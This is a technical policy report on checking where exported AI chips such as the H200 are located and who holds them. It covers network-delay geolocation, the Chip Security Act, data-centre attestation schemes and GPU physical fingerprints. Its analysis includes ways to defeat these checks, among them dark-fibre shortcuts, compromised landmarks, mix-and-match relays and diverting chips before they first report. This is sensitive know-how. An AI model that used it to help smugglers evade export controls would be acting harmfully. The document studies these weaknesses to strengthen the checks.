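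Alpay and Alpay's earlier run was discouraging. The machine was supposed to be in Sofia, Bulgaria, and they obtained times for 30 of 48 landmarks. The tightest disk had a radius of 3,168 km, which corresponds to a round trip of about 32 ms. The paper reports that the disks rejected 9 of 11 decoys, but its detailed results list only ten, of which the disks wrongly accepted one, Reykjavik. Alpay and Alpay ruled out Reykjavik using other evidence, including the machine's internet address, which belonged to a Bulgarian telecoms company. The address is acceptable evidence about an honest provider, but a smuggler could route traffic through a Bulgarian address from anywhere.

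For two later runs, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices called probes, which timed connections to the rented machines.

| Machine | Landmarks used | Tightest disk | Distance from the claimed site | Decoys rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier run, Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Continental scale only | 9 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200, a Blackwell GPU | 168 of 169 | 79 km | Within 44 km | 11 of 11 |

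The distance to the nearest good landmark explains most of the difference between the V100 and the B200. The round trip between one probe and the B200's machine took 0.79 ms, and no landmark was as close to the V100. A disk with a radius of 3,168 km around Kuala Lumpur would include Shenzhen, while one with a radius of 298 km would not reach Bangkok. The authority would therefore gain far more from one landmark near each cluster of data centres than from a hundred on other continents.

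One of the 169 probes in the B200 run reported a round trip of less than a millisecond, which is physically impossible from its distant registered location. Its operator had presumably registered it in the wrong place. Alpay and Alpay discarded it because it conflicted with the other 168. With only three or four landmarks, a wrongly registered one would be much harder to identify, and its disk can exclude the chip's true position.

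These runs show that public landmarks can locate a cooperative machine to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. No provider tried to deceive the test. The probes timed a connection to the host's network port without requiring a signature from the GPU, so any computer could have answered. Alpay and Alpay propose identifying the GPU by its physical fingerprint instead, but measuring the fingerprint takes much longer than the timed exchange it would have to accompany.

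A signed check on a real accelerator would be more relevant to export controls. Avellar and Grunewald report that someone has prototyped a "rudimentary version" on H100s, and the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also refers to a demonstration on that chip. Avellar and Grunewald give no figures for the prototype's accuracy, its signing time or the number of landmarks. The prototype is evidence that an H100 can take part in such an exchange, but it has not been shown how small a disk the check can narrow the chip's location to, or whether it withstands a hostile owner.

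### Running the landmarks

Avellar and Grunewald, citing Brass and Aarne, put the cost of the firmware at under $1 million and that of a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about the price of 55 of the servers in the $170 million smuggling case. The estimate comes from the think tank that proposed the method, where Grunewald works, but it would have to be too low by a very large factor for cost to become the main objection.

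Avellar and Grunewald also describe ways to evade the check. One is to shorten the delay with "dark fibre", spare cable that a company can lease for its own use. A private cable is still subject to the distance bound, but it can be faster than the ordinary internet, where detours and routers reduce the effective speed to roughly 4/9 of *c*. At that speed, a round trip between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen takes about 38 ms. If the authority concluded that any answer within 30 ms must come from outside China, a smuggler with a direct cable could answer a few milliseconds under the limit. This method would not work against a limit of 5 ms, which is based on physics instead of typical traffic.

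An attacker could also take over a landmark and report false times. The authority could guard against this by requiring landmarks run by different organisations to agree, although the extra landmarks would also need to be close to the data centre.

The most serious gap is that the check cannot locate a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, because a chip can answer only when someone has installed it and connected it to a network. Smugglers can therefore divert a chip before it has ever answered a challenge. The authority could set a deadline for each chip's first reply, but the deadline would have to allow for construction delays, and the chip could have been in China for months by the time it expired.

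A deadline is useful only if someone knows where each chip should be. According to Tavenner, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central registry that links each chip to a location, together with dense landmarks near countries where the risk of diversion is high.

### Delay checks against other methods

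CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, compared delay with the other ways to locate a chip. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. The study sorted the methods into five categories:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, by GPS, by the networks a chip connects to, or by ping delay

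It judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. None of the other methods met the security criterion.

CSET compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. This consistency suggests that the ranking does not depend on the exact values the researchers chose, though every scenario could share a mistaken assumption, for example about how easily owners can extract keys. The comparison covers only value for money, so it does not show that pings can replace inspections. CSET recommends using both, with inspections to follow up leads.

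CSET is lukewarm about delay checks. It says they would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But it also found "significant shortcomings" that limit their value, and thinks these have had too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic and rate the method's effectiveness as "high", the same as on-site inspections. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be worthwhile even if some people evade it, as long as evasion becomes more expensive. CSET accepts that benefit but gives more weight to what the check would miss.

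CSET recommends that a single organisation know the intended location of every chip and report any chip that is elsewhere, even after several changes of owner. It also recommends that an independent third party, certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, operate the landmark and reporting servers, so a chip designer would not have to report its own customers.

### Nvidia's location service

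Nvidia's existing arrangement has that conflict of interest. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which will soon be compulsory for neoclouds outside the US, began as an optional service. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that the software uses the GPU's confidential-computing features and measures the communication delay to Nvidia's own servers. Its accuracy is comparable to that of other internet-based location services, enough to indicate a country. According to TechInformed, the customer installs the software, and Nvidia demonstrated the location feature privately before releasing it.

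The value of Nvidia's delay measurement as evidence depends on which computer does the timing. If the program on the customer's machine measures the delay, the owner can modify the program to report any number. If Nvidia's server times the exchange and the GPU signs the nonce within it, the program only carries messages, and the owner gains nothing by altering it. Nvidia has not said publicly which design it uses. Either is adequate for an operator monitoring its own machines, but the export authority can rely only on the second.

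Avellar and Grunewald write that the location feature will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. An H200 already in Malaysia belongs to the previous generation, so it might not get the feature until later.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would turn location checks from a company's policy into a legal requirement. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In July, congressional leaders moved to attach it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported China's response in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

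*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to approve the plan, did so on 3 December. A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill five days later, and *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act among the three measures in the negotiated text. As of 9 December, the bill still needed votes in both chambers. Its chances are good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

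The committee's March version of the bill requires less than the phrase "chip tracking" suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Secretary of Commerce must require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible on the day the law takes effect. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits".

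Under this wording, ping-based checks are one of about four options, and the Commerce Department decides which to require. A yearly visit from an auditor might be enough for an H200 to meet the requirement without responding to pings from a landmark. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. The objection seems sound, and it is one reason to favour landmarks, which can send a challenge without notice. Negotiators may have changed the wording before adding the measure to the defence bill.

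Even a strict version would need good licensing records. Faisal notes that the US government still permits H200 sales to China case by case, so an H200 that responds from Shenzhen may be there legally.

### The argument over feasibility

Both sides agree that smuggling happens. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that the company had complied with export controls.

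The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

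Foster supports the bill and was recalling a private conversation, so his account deserves some caution. But Nvidia's software already estimates location from delay, which makes "infeasible" hard to defend for the basic technique. "Untested" is a stronger objection. Alpay and Alpay located cooperative machines, and the H100 prototype has no published figures. Nobody seems to have reported a trial in which skilled attackers with physical access tried to make a chip in one country appear to be in another. An Nvidia engineer could therefore truthfully say that the company can build the check, even though the association would be right to say that no one knows how well it would work against a smuggler.

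CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that backs the bill, says that the bill mandates no specific technology and that on-site audits would suit data centres with no internet connection. This flexibility answers the complaint that the bill would force companies to use an unproven method. But it also weakens the claim that the bill would produce good evidence of location, because companies could choose a weaker method unless the Commerce Department stopped them.

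Nvidia has also objected on security grounds, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund replies by quoting the bill, which states that nothing in it requires mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) A landmark check needs neither a kill switch nor geofencing, because the chip only has to sign a number and can keep working whatever the result. But the check would require new firmware that accepts outside messages, and a bug in it could let attackers in. Nvidia could reduce the risk by keeping the code small and letting outsiders read it.

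A more fundamental criticism, published in Tech Policy Press, is that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without its context. A GPU in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company, or it might be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The point about context is correct, and more precise timing would not address it. The H200 in Malaysia could reply within 2 ms every day for years while a customer in Shenzhen used it over the internet. To find that customer, the authority would need the cloud company's records of who rents the machine.

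## Custody: tying a machine to a known data centre

Network delay can place an H200 within a few dozen kilometres of a landmark, but an area that size could contain both a guarded data centre and a rented workshop. Custody is physical control of a machine, including control over who can enter the room, open the case, attach a probe or carry the server away. It can change without the machine moving, for example when a company sells a data centre with everything in it, and it can stay the same when a company moves a machine between two of its own sites.

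For the hospital, who has custody of the machine may matter more than where it is. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that users have to trust the place where the CVM runs, because Intel and AMD treat attacks like TEE.fail as out of scope. Intel advises customers to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting", but an ordinary attestation report doesn't include those properties, so a CPU in a workshop where someone could tap its memory produces the same kind of report as one in a guarded data centre.

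### A second root of trust

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, proposed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), in which the customer checks evidence from the data centre's own security hardware as well as from the CPU. That hardware is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server that records which software the server started. Software cannot overwrite the TPM's registers, called PCRs, but can only add to them:

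PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the hash of the next piece of software. The final value depends on every piece and the order in which they load, so an attacker cannot load altered software and then restore the expected value. On request, the TPM signs a quote containing its register values and a nonce.

Each TPM has a permanent endorsement key, which does much the same job as a GPU's device identity key. DCEA requires the cloud company to certify this key, but only for machines in its own data centres. The customer can then follow one chain of certificates to Intel and another to the cloud company, such as Google. A virtual machine normally uses a virtual TPM. This is software that the host runs, so it also needs a link to trusted hardware.

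In the simpler version of DCEA, the cloud company manages the host software and the virtual TPM, and the customer trusts it to set them up correctly. In the bare-metal version, someone rents a whole server and installs their own host software, which may be hostile. The bare-metal version works as follows:

1. When the host starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), the virtual TPM and a small attestation program. It records the results in PCRs 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
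2. The virtual TPM creates an attestation key that works only while those two registers hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the key's public half.
3. The CVM includes a hash of that public key in its CPU quote.
4. The verifier checks the nonces, both quotes and both chains of certificates, then compares the two records of what the CVM started.

The comparison is possible because Intel's CPU keeps its own measurements of the CVM, which overlap with those in the virtual TPM:

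| Software covered | Virtual TPM | Intel CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | PCR 0 | MRTD |
| Firmware settings | PCRs 1 and 7 | RTMR 0 |
| Kernel and startup options | PCRs 2 to 5 | RTMR 1 |
| Applications | PCRs 8 to 15 | RTMR 2 |

Several PCRs correspond to one Intel register, so the values may not match directly. Software then has to replay the startup event log to compare them. AMD's CVMs have no equivalent of Intel's runtime registers, so DCEA does not yet work on them.

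### The mix-and-match relay

Rezabek and colleagues designed DCEA to stop an attack they call "mix-and-match". The attacker runs the CVM on a server in his own workshop, where he can tap the memory, and rents a second server from Google. When the verifier requests TPM evidence, the attacker forwards the request to the rented server. The verifier then receives genuine quotes from the CPU in the workshop and a TPM in Google's data centre, both with the right nonce.

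Comparing the registers exposes the trick if the two machines run different software. But Rezabek and colleagues stress that the registers do not identify a machine, because two servers with the same firmware, kernel and hypervisor record the same values. A careful attacker would therefore install identical software on both. DCEA then relies on the restricted attestation key, which the attacker cannot use in the workshop because it works only on the approved host.

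That stops the attacker from moving the key, but he could leave it at Google and forward questions to it. The approved host software could prevent this by answering only for CVMs on its own machine, or the cloud company could publish a list of which CPU shares a server with which TPM. Intel's quotes already come with a unique hardware identifier, but Rezabek and colleagues' verification steps do not compare it with such a list.

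Phala, which provides confidential cloud services, documents a variant for Google Cloud in which the virtual TPM signs a hash of the CPU's quote. The hash shows that whoever requested the signature already had the quote. They could have obtained it from another machine, so the hash alone would not stop a relay either.

*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) mentions limits on response times as a further defence, since they would make long detours visible. The detour would have to be very long to stand out, because a virtual TPM takes about 300 ms to produce a quote, while a relay to a data centre 500 km away adds only about 5 ms over a straight fibre.

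### What the security proof assumes

Rezabek and colleagues also give a proof in the universal-composability framework, which compares a real protocol with an ideal one. Their ideal is a TEE with a built-in command that proves the TEE is in the cloud. The proof has to show that no outside observer could tell the real protocol from the ideal, whatever the attacker does. Engineers could then build DCEA into a larger system and reason about it as if it were the ideal TEE.

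According to the proof, DCEA meets this standard against an attacker who controls the host software and its messages, and who chooses which parties to corrupt before the protocol begins. The proof assumes that the CPU and TPM are genuine, that the cloud company issues its certificates correctly, and that nobody attacks the hardware physically. One step also depends on a conjecture from AGATE, the earlier framework on which the proof builds. The proof's argument against the relay is that the attestation key cannot work on another machine, which does not seem to cover an attacker who forwards the questions instead.

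Even a complete proof would not be evidence that the data centre is honest, because the data centre's honesty is one of its assumptions.

### Overhead on Google Cloud

Rezabek and colleagues timed each part of the process 500 times. Getting a quote took about 0.3 seconds from a virtual TPM and 0.55 seconds from a physical one. The CPU's attestation took about 0.05 seconds in a CVM on Google Cloud, but 1.1 seconds on a local bare-metal server. Comparing the measurements took another 0.2 seconds.

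The reported total is roughly 0.6 seconds. The slower figures, for a physical TPM and a bare-metal server, add up to about 1.85 seconds. Either delay would be acceptable to a hospital that checks once before uploading its records.

Availability is a bigger obstacle. Of the five cloud companies Rezabek and colleagues surveyed, only Google fully supported the hardware for both versions of DCEA. Cloud companies would also have to issue the TPM certificates the scheme needs.

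### Adding the GPU

The prototype covers only CPUs, so it could show the hospital that its CVM is in Google's data centre even if the H200 that processes the records is somewhere else.

One way to include the GPU is to nest its report in the CPU's quote, as Targon does. In the formal description of DCEA, the CVM puts this hash in the quote's report-data field:

*B* = SHA-384(*pk*_AK ‖ *n*)

*pk*_AK is the public half of the virtual TPM's attestation key, and *n* is the nonce. The CVM could add the GPU report *R* to the same hash:

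*B*′ = SHA-384(*pk*_AK ‖ *n* ‖ *R*)

The CVM's software would have to accept *R* only from the GPU with which its driver shares session keys. The host would also need checking, because it carries the encrypted traffic between the driver and the GPU, and hostile host software could forward that traffic over a network to a GPU in another building. Running a whole job this way might be very slow, but an attestation exchange takes only a few messages. DCEA's measurement of the host could rule this out if the approved software connected CVMs only to GPUs in the same server.

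The cloud company could instead certify each GPU's device identity key. This would suit the export authority better, because the certificate would identify the GPU and not the server around it. The hospital would still need session binding to know that its work was running on the certified GPU.

### Certificates and lists of approved machines

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, takes this more direct approach for CPUs, without the TPM. An organisation reads each CPU's unique identifier from evidence signed by the manufacturer, then issues its own certificate for that identifier. The verifier does ordinary attestation and checks that the identifier in the CPU's evidence matches the one in the organisation's certificate.

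The mix-and-match attacker fails this check because the CPU in his workshop has an identifier that the organisation never certified. Extracting that CPU's attestation key would not help him, since Intel's certificate ties the key to the same identifier. The organisation must still know that nobody extracted a CPU's key before delivery. For this reason, Sakurai suggests resetting a machine's platform information at deployment.

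TEE Anchor is also faster than DCEA. It added about 5.2 ms to the verification of an Intel CVM, and every operation Sakurai measured took less than 10 ms. Leaving out the TPM avoids attacks such as TPM-Fail, which needs no physical access. But TEE Anchor does not check the host software, so it would not detect a hostile hypervisor in a well-guarded building. Sakurai tested only CPUs, though an organisation could issue the same kind of certificate for an H200's device identity key.

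Google already runs a public registry of approved machines. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how a customer extracts the CPU's identifier from the certificate in an Intel quote and looks it up in the registry. The entry gives the host's zone and the date Google last provisioned the host's attestation certificates. A second check links the quote to one customer's virtual machine through a hash of the machine's project number, zone and instance number. Flashbots, a blockchain research company whose staff helped develop DCEA, has added the registry check to its verification software.

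Flashbots would prefer a system that any hosting company could adopt, such as Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements. With these endorsements, the owner or a fleet manager signs a statement that a machine with a particular identifier belongs to a named organisation. The draft standard by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, has no built-in way to revoke an endorsement before it expires. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes, but the default in Intel's software is five years.

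A long lifetime is risky because an endorsement records who had the machine when someone last updated the inventory. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach give the example of a dishonest operator who takes an endorsed machine out of the building. If the operator did this a month into a five-year endorsement, the machine could keep passing for four years and eleven months. A factory reset would change its identifier and end the match, but the operator would have no reason to perform one. DCEA has the same weakness, because moving the server also moves its TPM.

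The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai also describes, relies less on any one company's records. Several independent organisations maintain a shared registry that links CPU identifiers to physical locations. Members can witness a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai considers this costly compared with letting each organisation certify its own machines. For an export authority, though, an independent witness could be worth the cost.

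### Binding to an IP address

Targon's providers are anonymous, so it has no trusted data centre to certify their machines. Instead, it ties each confidential virtual machine (CVM) to an IP address, which Patidar and colleagues list as their defence against replaying the CVM on different hardware.

An IP address is much weaker evidence than a certificate for a CPU or TPM, because it identifies a network connection rather than a machine. Several servers behind one router can share an address, so an owner could replace the hardware without changing the address. Under TEE Anchor, the owner would need a certified CPU's key or a false certificate to pass off an uncertified CPU as certified.

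The address also doesn't establish custody at the start. If a provider first connects from a workshop, Targon records the workshop's address and treats it as correct from then on. The binding may still deter casual copying, and it requires almost no resources.

### When the operator has a reason to cheat

DCEA assumes the data-centre operator is a disinterested third party. Rezabek and colleagues call this "economically rational", arguing that the operator would lose far more in reputation and future revenue from a physical attack than it could gain.

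Concern for its reputation would plausibly keep Google from stealing the data of a hospital that rents its GPUs. One hospital's records are worth little compared with Google's cloud business, and other customers might leave if they learned of the theft. Reputation is a weaker restraint on individuals, who can keep the gains while the company bears the loss. The co-founder arrested in the Super Micro smuggling case came from an established company with a reputation to lose. The economic argument also doesn't apply when a government orders a cloud company to give it access.

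The assumption fails for the H200 in Malaysia, because the operator is the party the export authority is inspecting. An owner who wanted to ship the GPU to Shenzhen could use a valid signature to certify falsely that it was still in the licensed building. A small company set up to buy chips for resale might have no other customers to lose if it were caught. The November 2026 export rule makes the problem worse, because the largest cloud companies, for which the assumption is most plausible, can use its exemption for companies with US headquarters.

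*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) argues that nobody with an incentive to cheat should have physical access to the machine that produces the evidence, and recommends a neutral host such as a cloud company. Export controls could require the buyer to house its GPUs in someone else's data centre. The host could record the GPUs' keys, control access to the room and report any GPU that was removed. It would have less to gain from smuggling than the buyer, although it would still depend on the buyer for rent.

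The authority could also certify the machines itself. An inspector would visit the building, have each GPU sign a nonce, and issue a certificate for the GPU's device identity key. The certificate might be valid for three months, but the owner could still move the GPU during that time. To cover the time between visits, the inspector could put the server in a tamper-evident enclosure that records intrusions. Rezabek and colleagues suggest such enclosures for machines outside the cloud.

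## Physical fingerprints: recognising a chip by its behaviour

An inspector's certificate covers only a GPU's key, so it does not protect against a clone that holds a copy of that key. A physical fingerprint identifies the chip by its behaviour. The export authority has the chip perform a task, measures small details of how it does so, and compares them with measurements from enrolment. A small computer with a copied key would not behave like the enrolled H200.

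### Why two chips of one design differ

A GPU contains billions of transistors, tiny switches that a factory prints onto silicon, and no two are exactly alike. *A Hardware Fingerprint Using GPU Core Frequency Variations* (Li, Fu and Luo, 2015) divides the causes into random and systematic ones. One random cause is that the atoms added to the silicon to control its conductivity land in slightly different places in each transistor. Flaws in the lens that projects the circuit pattern are systematic because they affect neighbouring transistors in similar ways. Both causes change a transistor's speed by altering the length of the channel that current crosses and the voltage at which the transistor switches on. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues observed that the fastest core in a GPU could have up to 2.2 times the frequency of the slowest.

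Systematic variation is less useful for telling chips apart, because some of it may recur at the same position on every chip. Garcia-Bosque and colleagues (2020), in *Proposal and Analysis of a Novel Class of PUFs Based on GARO*, also note that it makes up a significant part of the variation in ring oscillators, simple looped circuits that engineers often use to measure such differences.

Factory defects also create differences between chips of the same model. The full H100 design has 144 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do the GPU's arithmetic, but Nvidia enables only 132 on the main server version. This lets it sell chips in which some blocks are faulty, so two H100s can have different blocks switched off.

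Software can reveal these differences by running the same small job on each part of the GPU in turn and timing it. It can also look for errors, since the circuits that fail first under strain vary from chip to chip. Or it can have many threads (small programs running in parallel) compete for the same lock and record the order in which they acquire it.

A fingerprint can work even if its cause is unknown. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) identified GPUs by timing but did not establish why their timings differ. The cores in a GPU normally share a clock, so a core with faster transistors does not simply finish its work earlier. Graphics experts consulted for the paper suggested that the cause could be differences in power consumption or in the response to temperature. While the cause is unknown, it is hard to predict which repairs, driver updates or changes in cooling would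 alter a chip's fingerprint.

### Four properties

Let *F*ᵢ(*c*) be the response of chip *i* to a challenge *c*, such as a random seed that determines which threads race and when they start. A fingerprint that can stand up to a hostile owner needs four properties:

- *Stability.* If chip *i* receives *c* twice, its two responses are nearly the same.
- *Uniqueness.* If chips *i* and *j* both receive *c*, their responses are clearly different.
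- *Unpredictability.* Someone who has seen chip *i* answer many challenges still cannot work out its answer to a new one.
- *Unclonability.* Nobody can build a model or a second chip that gives chip *i*'s answer to a new challenge within the time allowed, even after studying chip *i* in a laboratory.

Many uses of fingerprints require only stability and uniqueness. *CPU-Auth* (2026), for instance, describes a hardware fingerprint as a physical property that varies enough between devices to identify one and stays stable over time and in changing conditions. According to the paper, such fingerprints are inherently less secure than a dedicated component for storing secrets, but much cheaper and easier to deploy widely.

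A fingerprint with only one possible response would be as easy to copy as a serial number. Tee and Happel point out that an owner could record the response to the first check, move the chip, and send the recording at every later check. Their scheme therefore uses a new seed for each check, drawn from a set too large for the owner to record every response in advance.

Unclonability is a stronger requirement than unpredictability, because the owner can not only collect old answers but also open the chip, map its circuits, or rewrite the test program to run faster. A successful copy must also meet the time limit, so a simulation that needs an hour to produce the right answer is no use if a real H200 responds in three seconds. But, as with signing, speeding up the real chip would give the owner time for a relay, and one spare second is enough for a message to travel anywhere on Earth and back.

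### Measuring errors and setting a threshold

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or procedure whose response to a challenge depends on manufacturing variation and is meant to be impossible to copy. The response is usually a string of *L* bits. Engineers compare two responses by their Hamming distance (HD), the number of positions at which they differ.

Suppose the authority enrols the response *r*ᵢ from chip *i* and later repeats the same challenge *m* times, getting responses *r*ᵢ,₁ to *r*ᵢ,ₘ. The average distance within the chip is

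*d*_within = (1/*m*) Σₜ HD(*r*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ,ₜ) / *L*

Ideally this is 0. Engineers often report 1 − *d*_within instead and call it reliability. For *k* different chips, the average distance between them is

*d*_between = [2 / (*k*(*k* − 1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ HD(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ) / *L*

The ideal is one half, because two unrelated random strings agree on about half their bits.

In practice a chip never repeats itself perfectly. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) lists temperature, supply voltage and ageing as causes of flipped bits, and suggests choosing the most stable bits at enrolment or using a longer fingerprint. The authority also has to set a threshold τ and accept any response whose distance *D* from the enrolled one is at most τ. This creates two kinds of error:

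False rejection rate = P(*D* > τ), when the right chip answers

False acceptance rate = P(*D* ≤ τ), when a different chip answers

Raising τ makes false rejections rarer and false acceptances more common. As an illustration, take a 64-bit response in which each bit has a 10% chance of flipping between measurements, and assume that different chips agree on each bit only by chance:

| Bits allowed to differ | Right chip rejected | Wrong chip accepted |
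|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 4.4 million |
| 16 | 1 time in 7,400 | 1 time in 26,000 |
| 20 | 1 time in 1.8 million | 1 time in 540 |

Allowing 16 differences might be acceptable for checking one H200 against its own record. But if customs officers seized an unknown chip and searched for it in a register of 100,000 GPUs, the same threshold would produce about four false matches. A longer response would reduce both error rates. The calculation assumes that the bits are independent, but systematic variation makes them correlated, so a real fingerprint of the same length would do worse.

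*Trusted IP solution in multi-tenant cloud FPGA platform* (2022) names uniqueness, randomness and bit error rate as the three most popular measures of a PUF. None of them measures how well a PUF resists imitation. The false acceptance rate in the table likewise accounts for a different chip giving its own responses, but not for an owner who has built a model of the enrolled chip.

### Keys, benchmarks and timed software

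Unlike a fused key, a fingerprint is noisy, and the owner can learn its responses by running the test program as often as they like. Its security depends on how hard the hardware is to imitate.

Some chips use a PUF to generate a key instead of storing one in fuses. At enrolment, the manufacturer records extra data that lets an error-correcting code correct noise in the PUF's output, so the chip can rebuild the same key each time it starts. The key exists only while the chip has power, which protects it from an attacker who opens a powered-down chip to read the fuses. But the verifier still checks only signatures, so an attacker who captured the key while the chip was running could clone the chip's identity, as with a fused key.

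A benchmark, which measures a GPU's speed, can expose a cheaper model but not a different H200, because all healthy H200s get similar scores.

Timed software attestation looks more like a fingerprint, because it also combines a challenge with a stopwatch, but it checks which code a GPU is running. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, developed a version for Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. They wanted to avoid depending on secrets embedded in hardware, since attackers have extracted such secrets before. Their method works as follows:

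1. A verifier program, running in a TEE on the server's CPU, loads a checking program onto the GPU and sends a fresh challenge to each multiprocessor.
2. The checking program computes a checksum (a short value that changes if the data changes) of its own code, mixed with the challenges.
3. The verifier computes the same checksum itself and compares the two. It also checks that the GPU answered on time.
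4. If both tests pass, the checking program confirms that the customer's code is unmodified, agrees on a secret key with the verifier, and runs the code.

Someone who altered the checking program would need extra instructions to hide the change, and those take time. To leave no spare capacity for them, the program occupies all the multiprocessors and as many registers as possible. Extra data then has to go into shared memory, which takes about 30 clock cycles to reach instead of 4.

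In step 3, the verifier can calculate the right answer because it is the same for every A100. A substituted A100 running the right code would therefore pass SAGE. A fingerprint response is different for each chip, so a verifier can only compare it with a record.

SAGE also needs conditions that the export authority does not have. The verifier must be in the same machine as the GPU, where a message takes about 500 nanoseconds. It must be given the GPU's exact model, number of cores, memory layout and clock speed. Ivanov and colleagues assume that nobody physically attacks the GPU chip or the CPU's TEE.

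| Method | What it tests | Would a different H200 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Fused key, or key from a PUF | Possession of a secret | Only with a copy of the secret |
| Physical fingerprint | The behaviour of one chip | It should fail |
| Benchmark | The speed of a model | Yes |
| Timed software attestation | The code running on a known model | Yes |

### Fingerprinting GPUs before 2026

Early work on GPUs looked for physical unclonable functions (PUFs) in existing memory. Static random-access memory (SRAM) is the fast memory inside processors. When it powers on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and slight imbalances make many cells settle the same way every time. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, tried to read this pattern before any software overwrote it. They failed on AMD CPUs. In one attempt, the program that starts the operating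 system had already left scraps of text in the registers.

Van Aubel and colleagues succeeded on the GTX 295, an older Nvidia graphics card. They could read 490,800 of the 491,520 bytes of shared memory in each GPU, and they tested 17 devices. Repeated readings from one device differed in about 5% of bits, while readings from different devices differed in 40% to 60%, which is good evidence that the pattern is stable and unique to each device. But a newer version of Nvidia's driver cleared much of the memory, and the method did not work on a newer Nvidia card. They also warned that anyone who could read the pattern could impersonate the machine.

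Li and colleagues proposed adding small circuits to a GPU to measure the speeds of 128 of its cores and convert each speed into two bits. They acknowledged that the resulting 256-bit string would be unsuitable for authentication on its own, because a forger could store it in another device's memory. Wear would also gradually slow the cores and change the string.

*G-PUF* (Forlin, Husemann and colleagues, 2020) used software alone to elicit a GPU's pattern of errors as a fingerprint, so it needed no new circuits. The reported reliability was 90.09%, meaning that roughly one bit in ten changed between readings. The uniformity was 55.61%, where the ideal is 50%, or equal numbers of ones and zeros.

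Laor and colleagues showed in 2022 that a website could fingerprint a visitor's GPU. Their method, DrawnApart, uses a script that has the browser draw a set of points. The script gives one execution unit a slow calculation and the others almost nothing to do, so the total drawing time depends mainly on that unit. It repeats this for different units and combinations of units, and a machine-learning program matches the resulting list of times to a known device.

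Researchers tested a fingerprinting program on 88 computers and phones in nine groups of near-identical devices. The best accuracy in each group ranged from 36.7% for six Samsung phones (16.7% by guessing) to 95.8% for ten computers with Nvidia GTX 1650 GPUs (10% by guessing). In another test, they swapped the processors, which had built-in GPUs, between two computers. The program then identified each computer as the one its processor had come from. Swapping the hard drives had no such effect. This is good evidence that the fingerprint came from the processor and not from the software or the rest of the computer.

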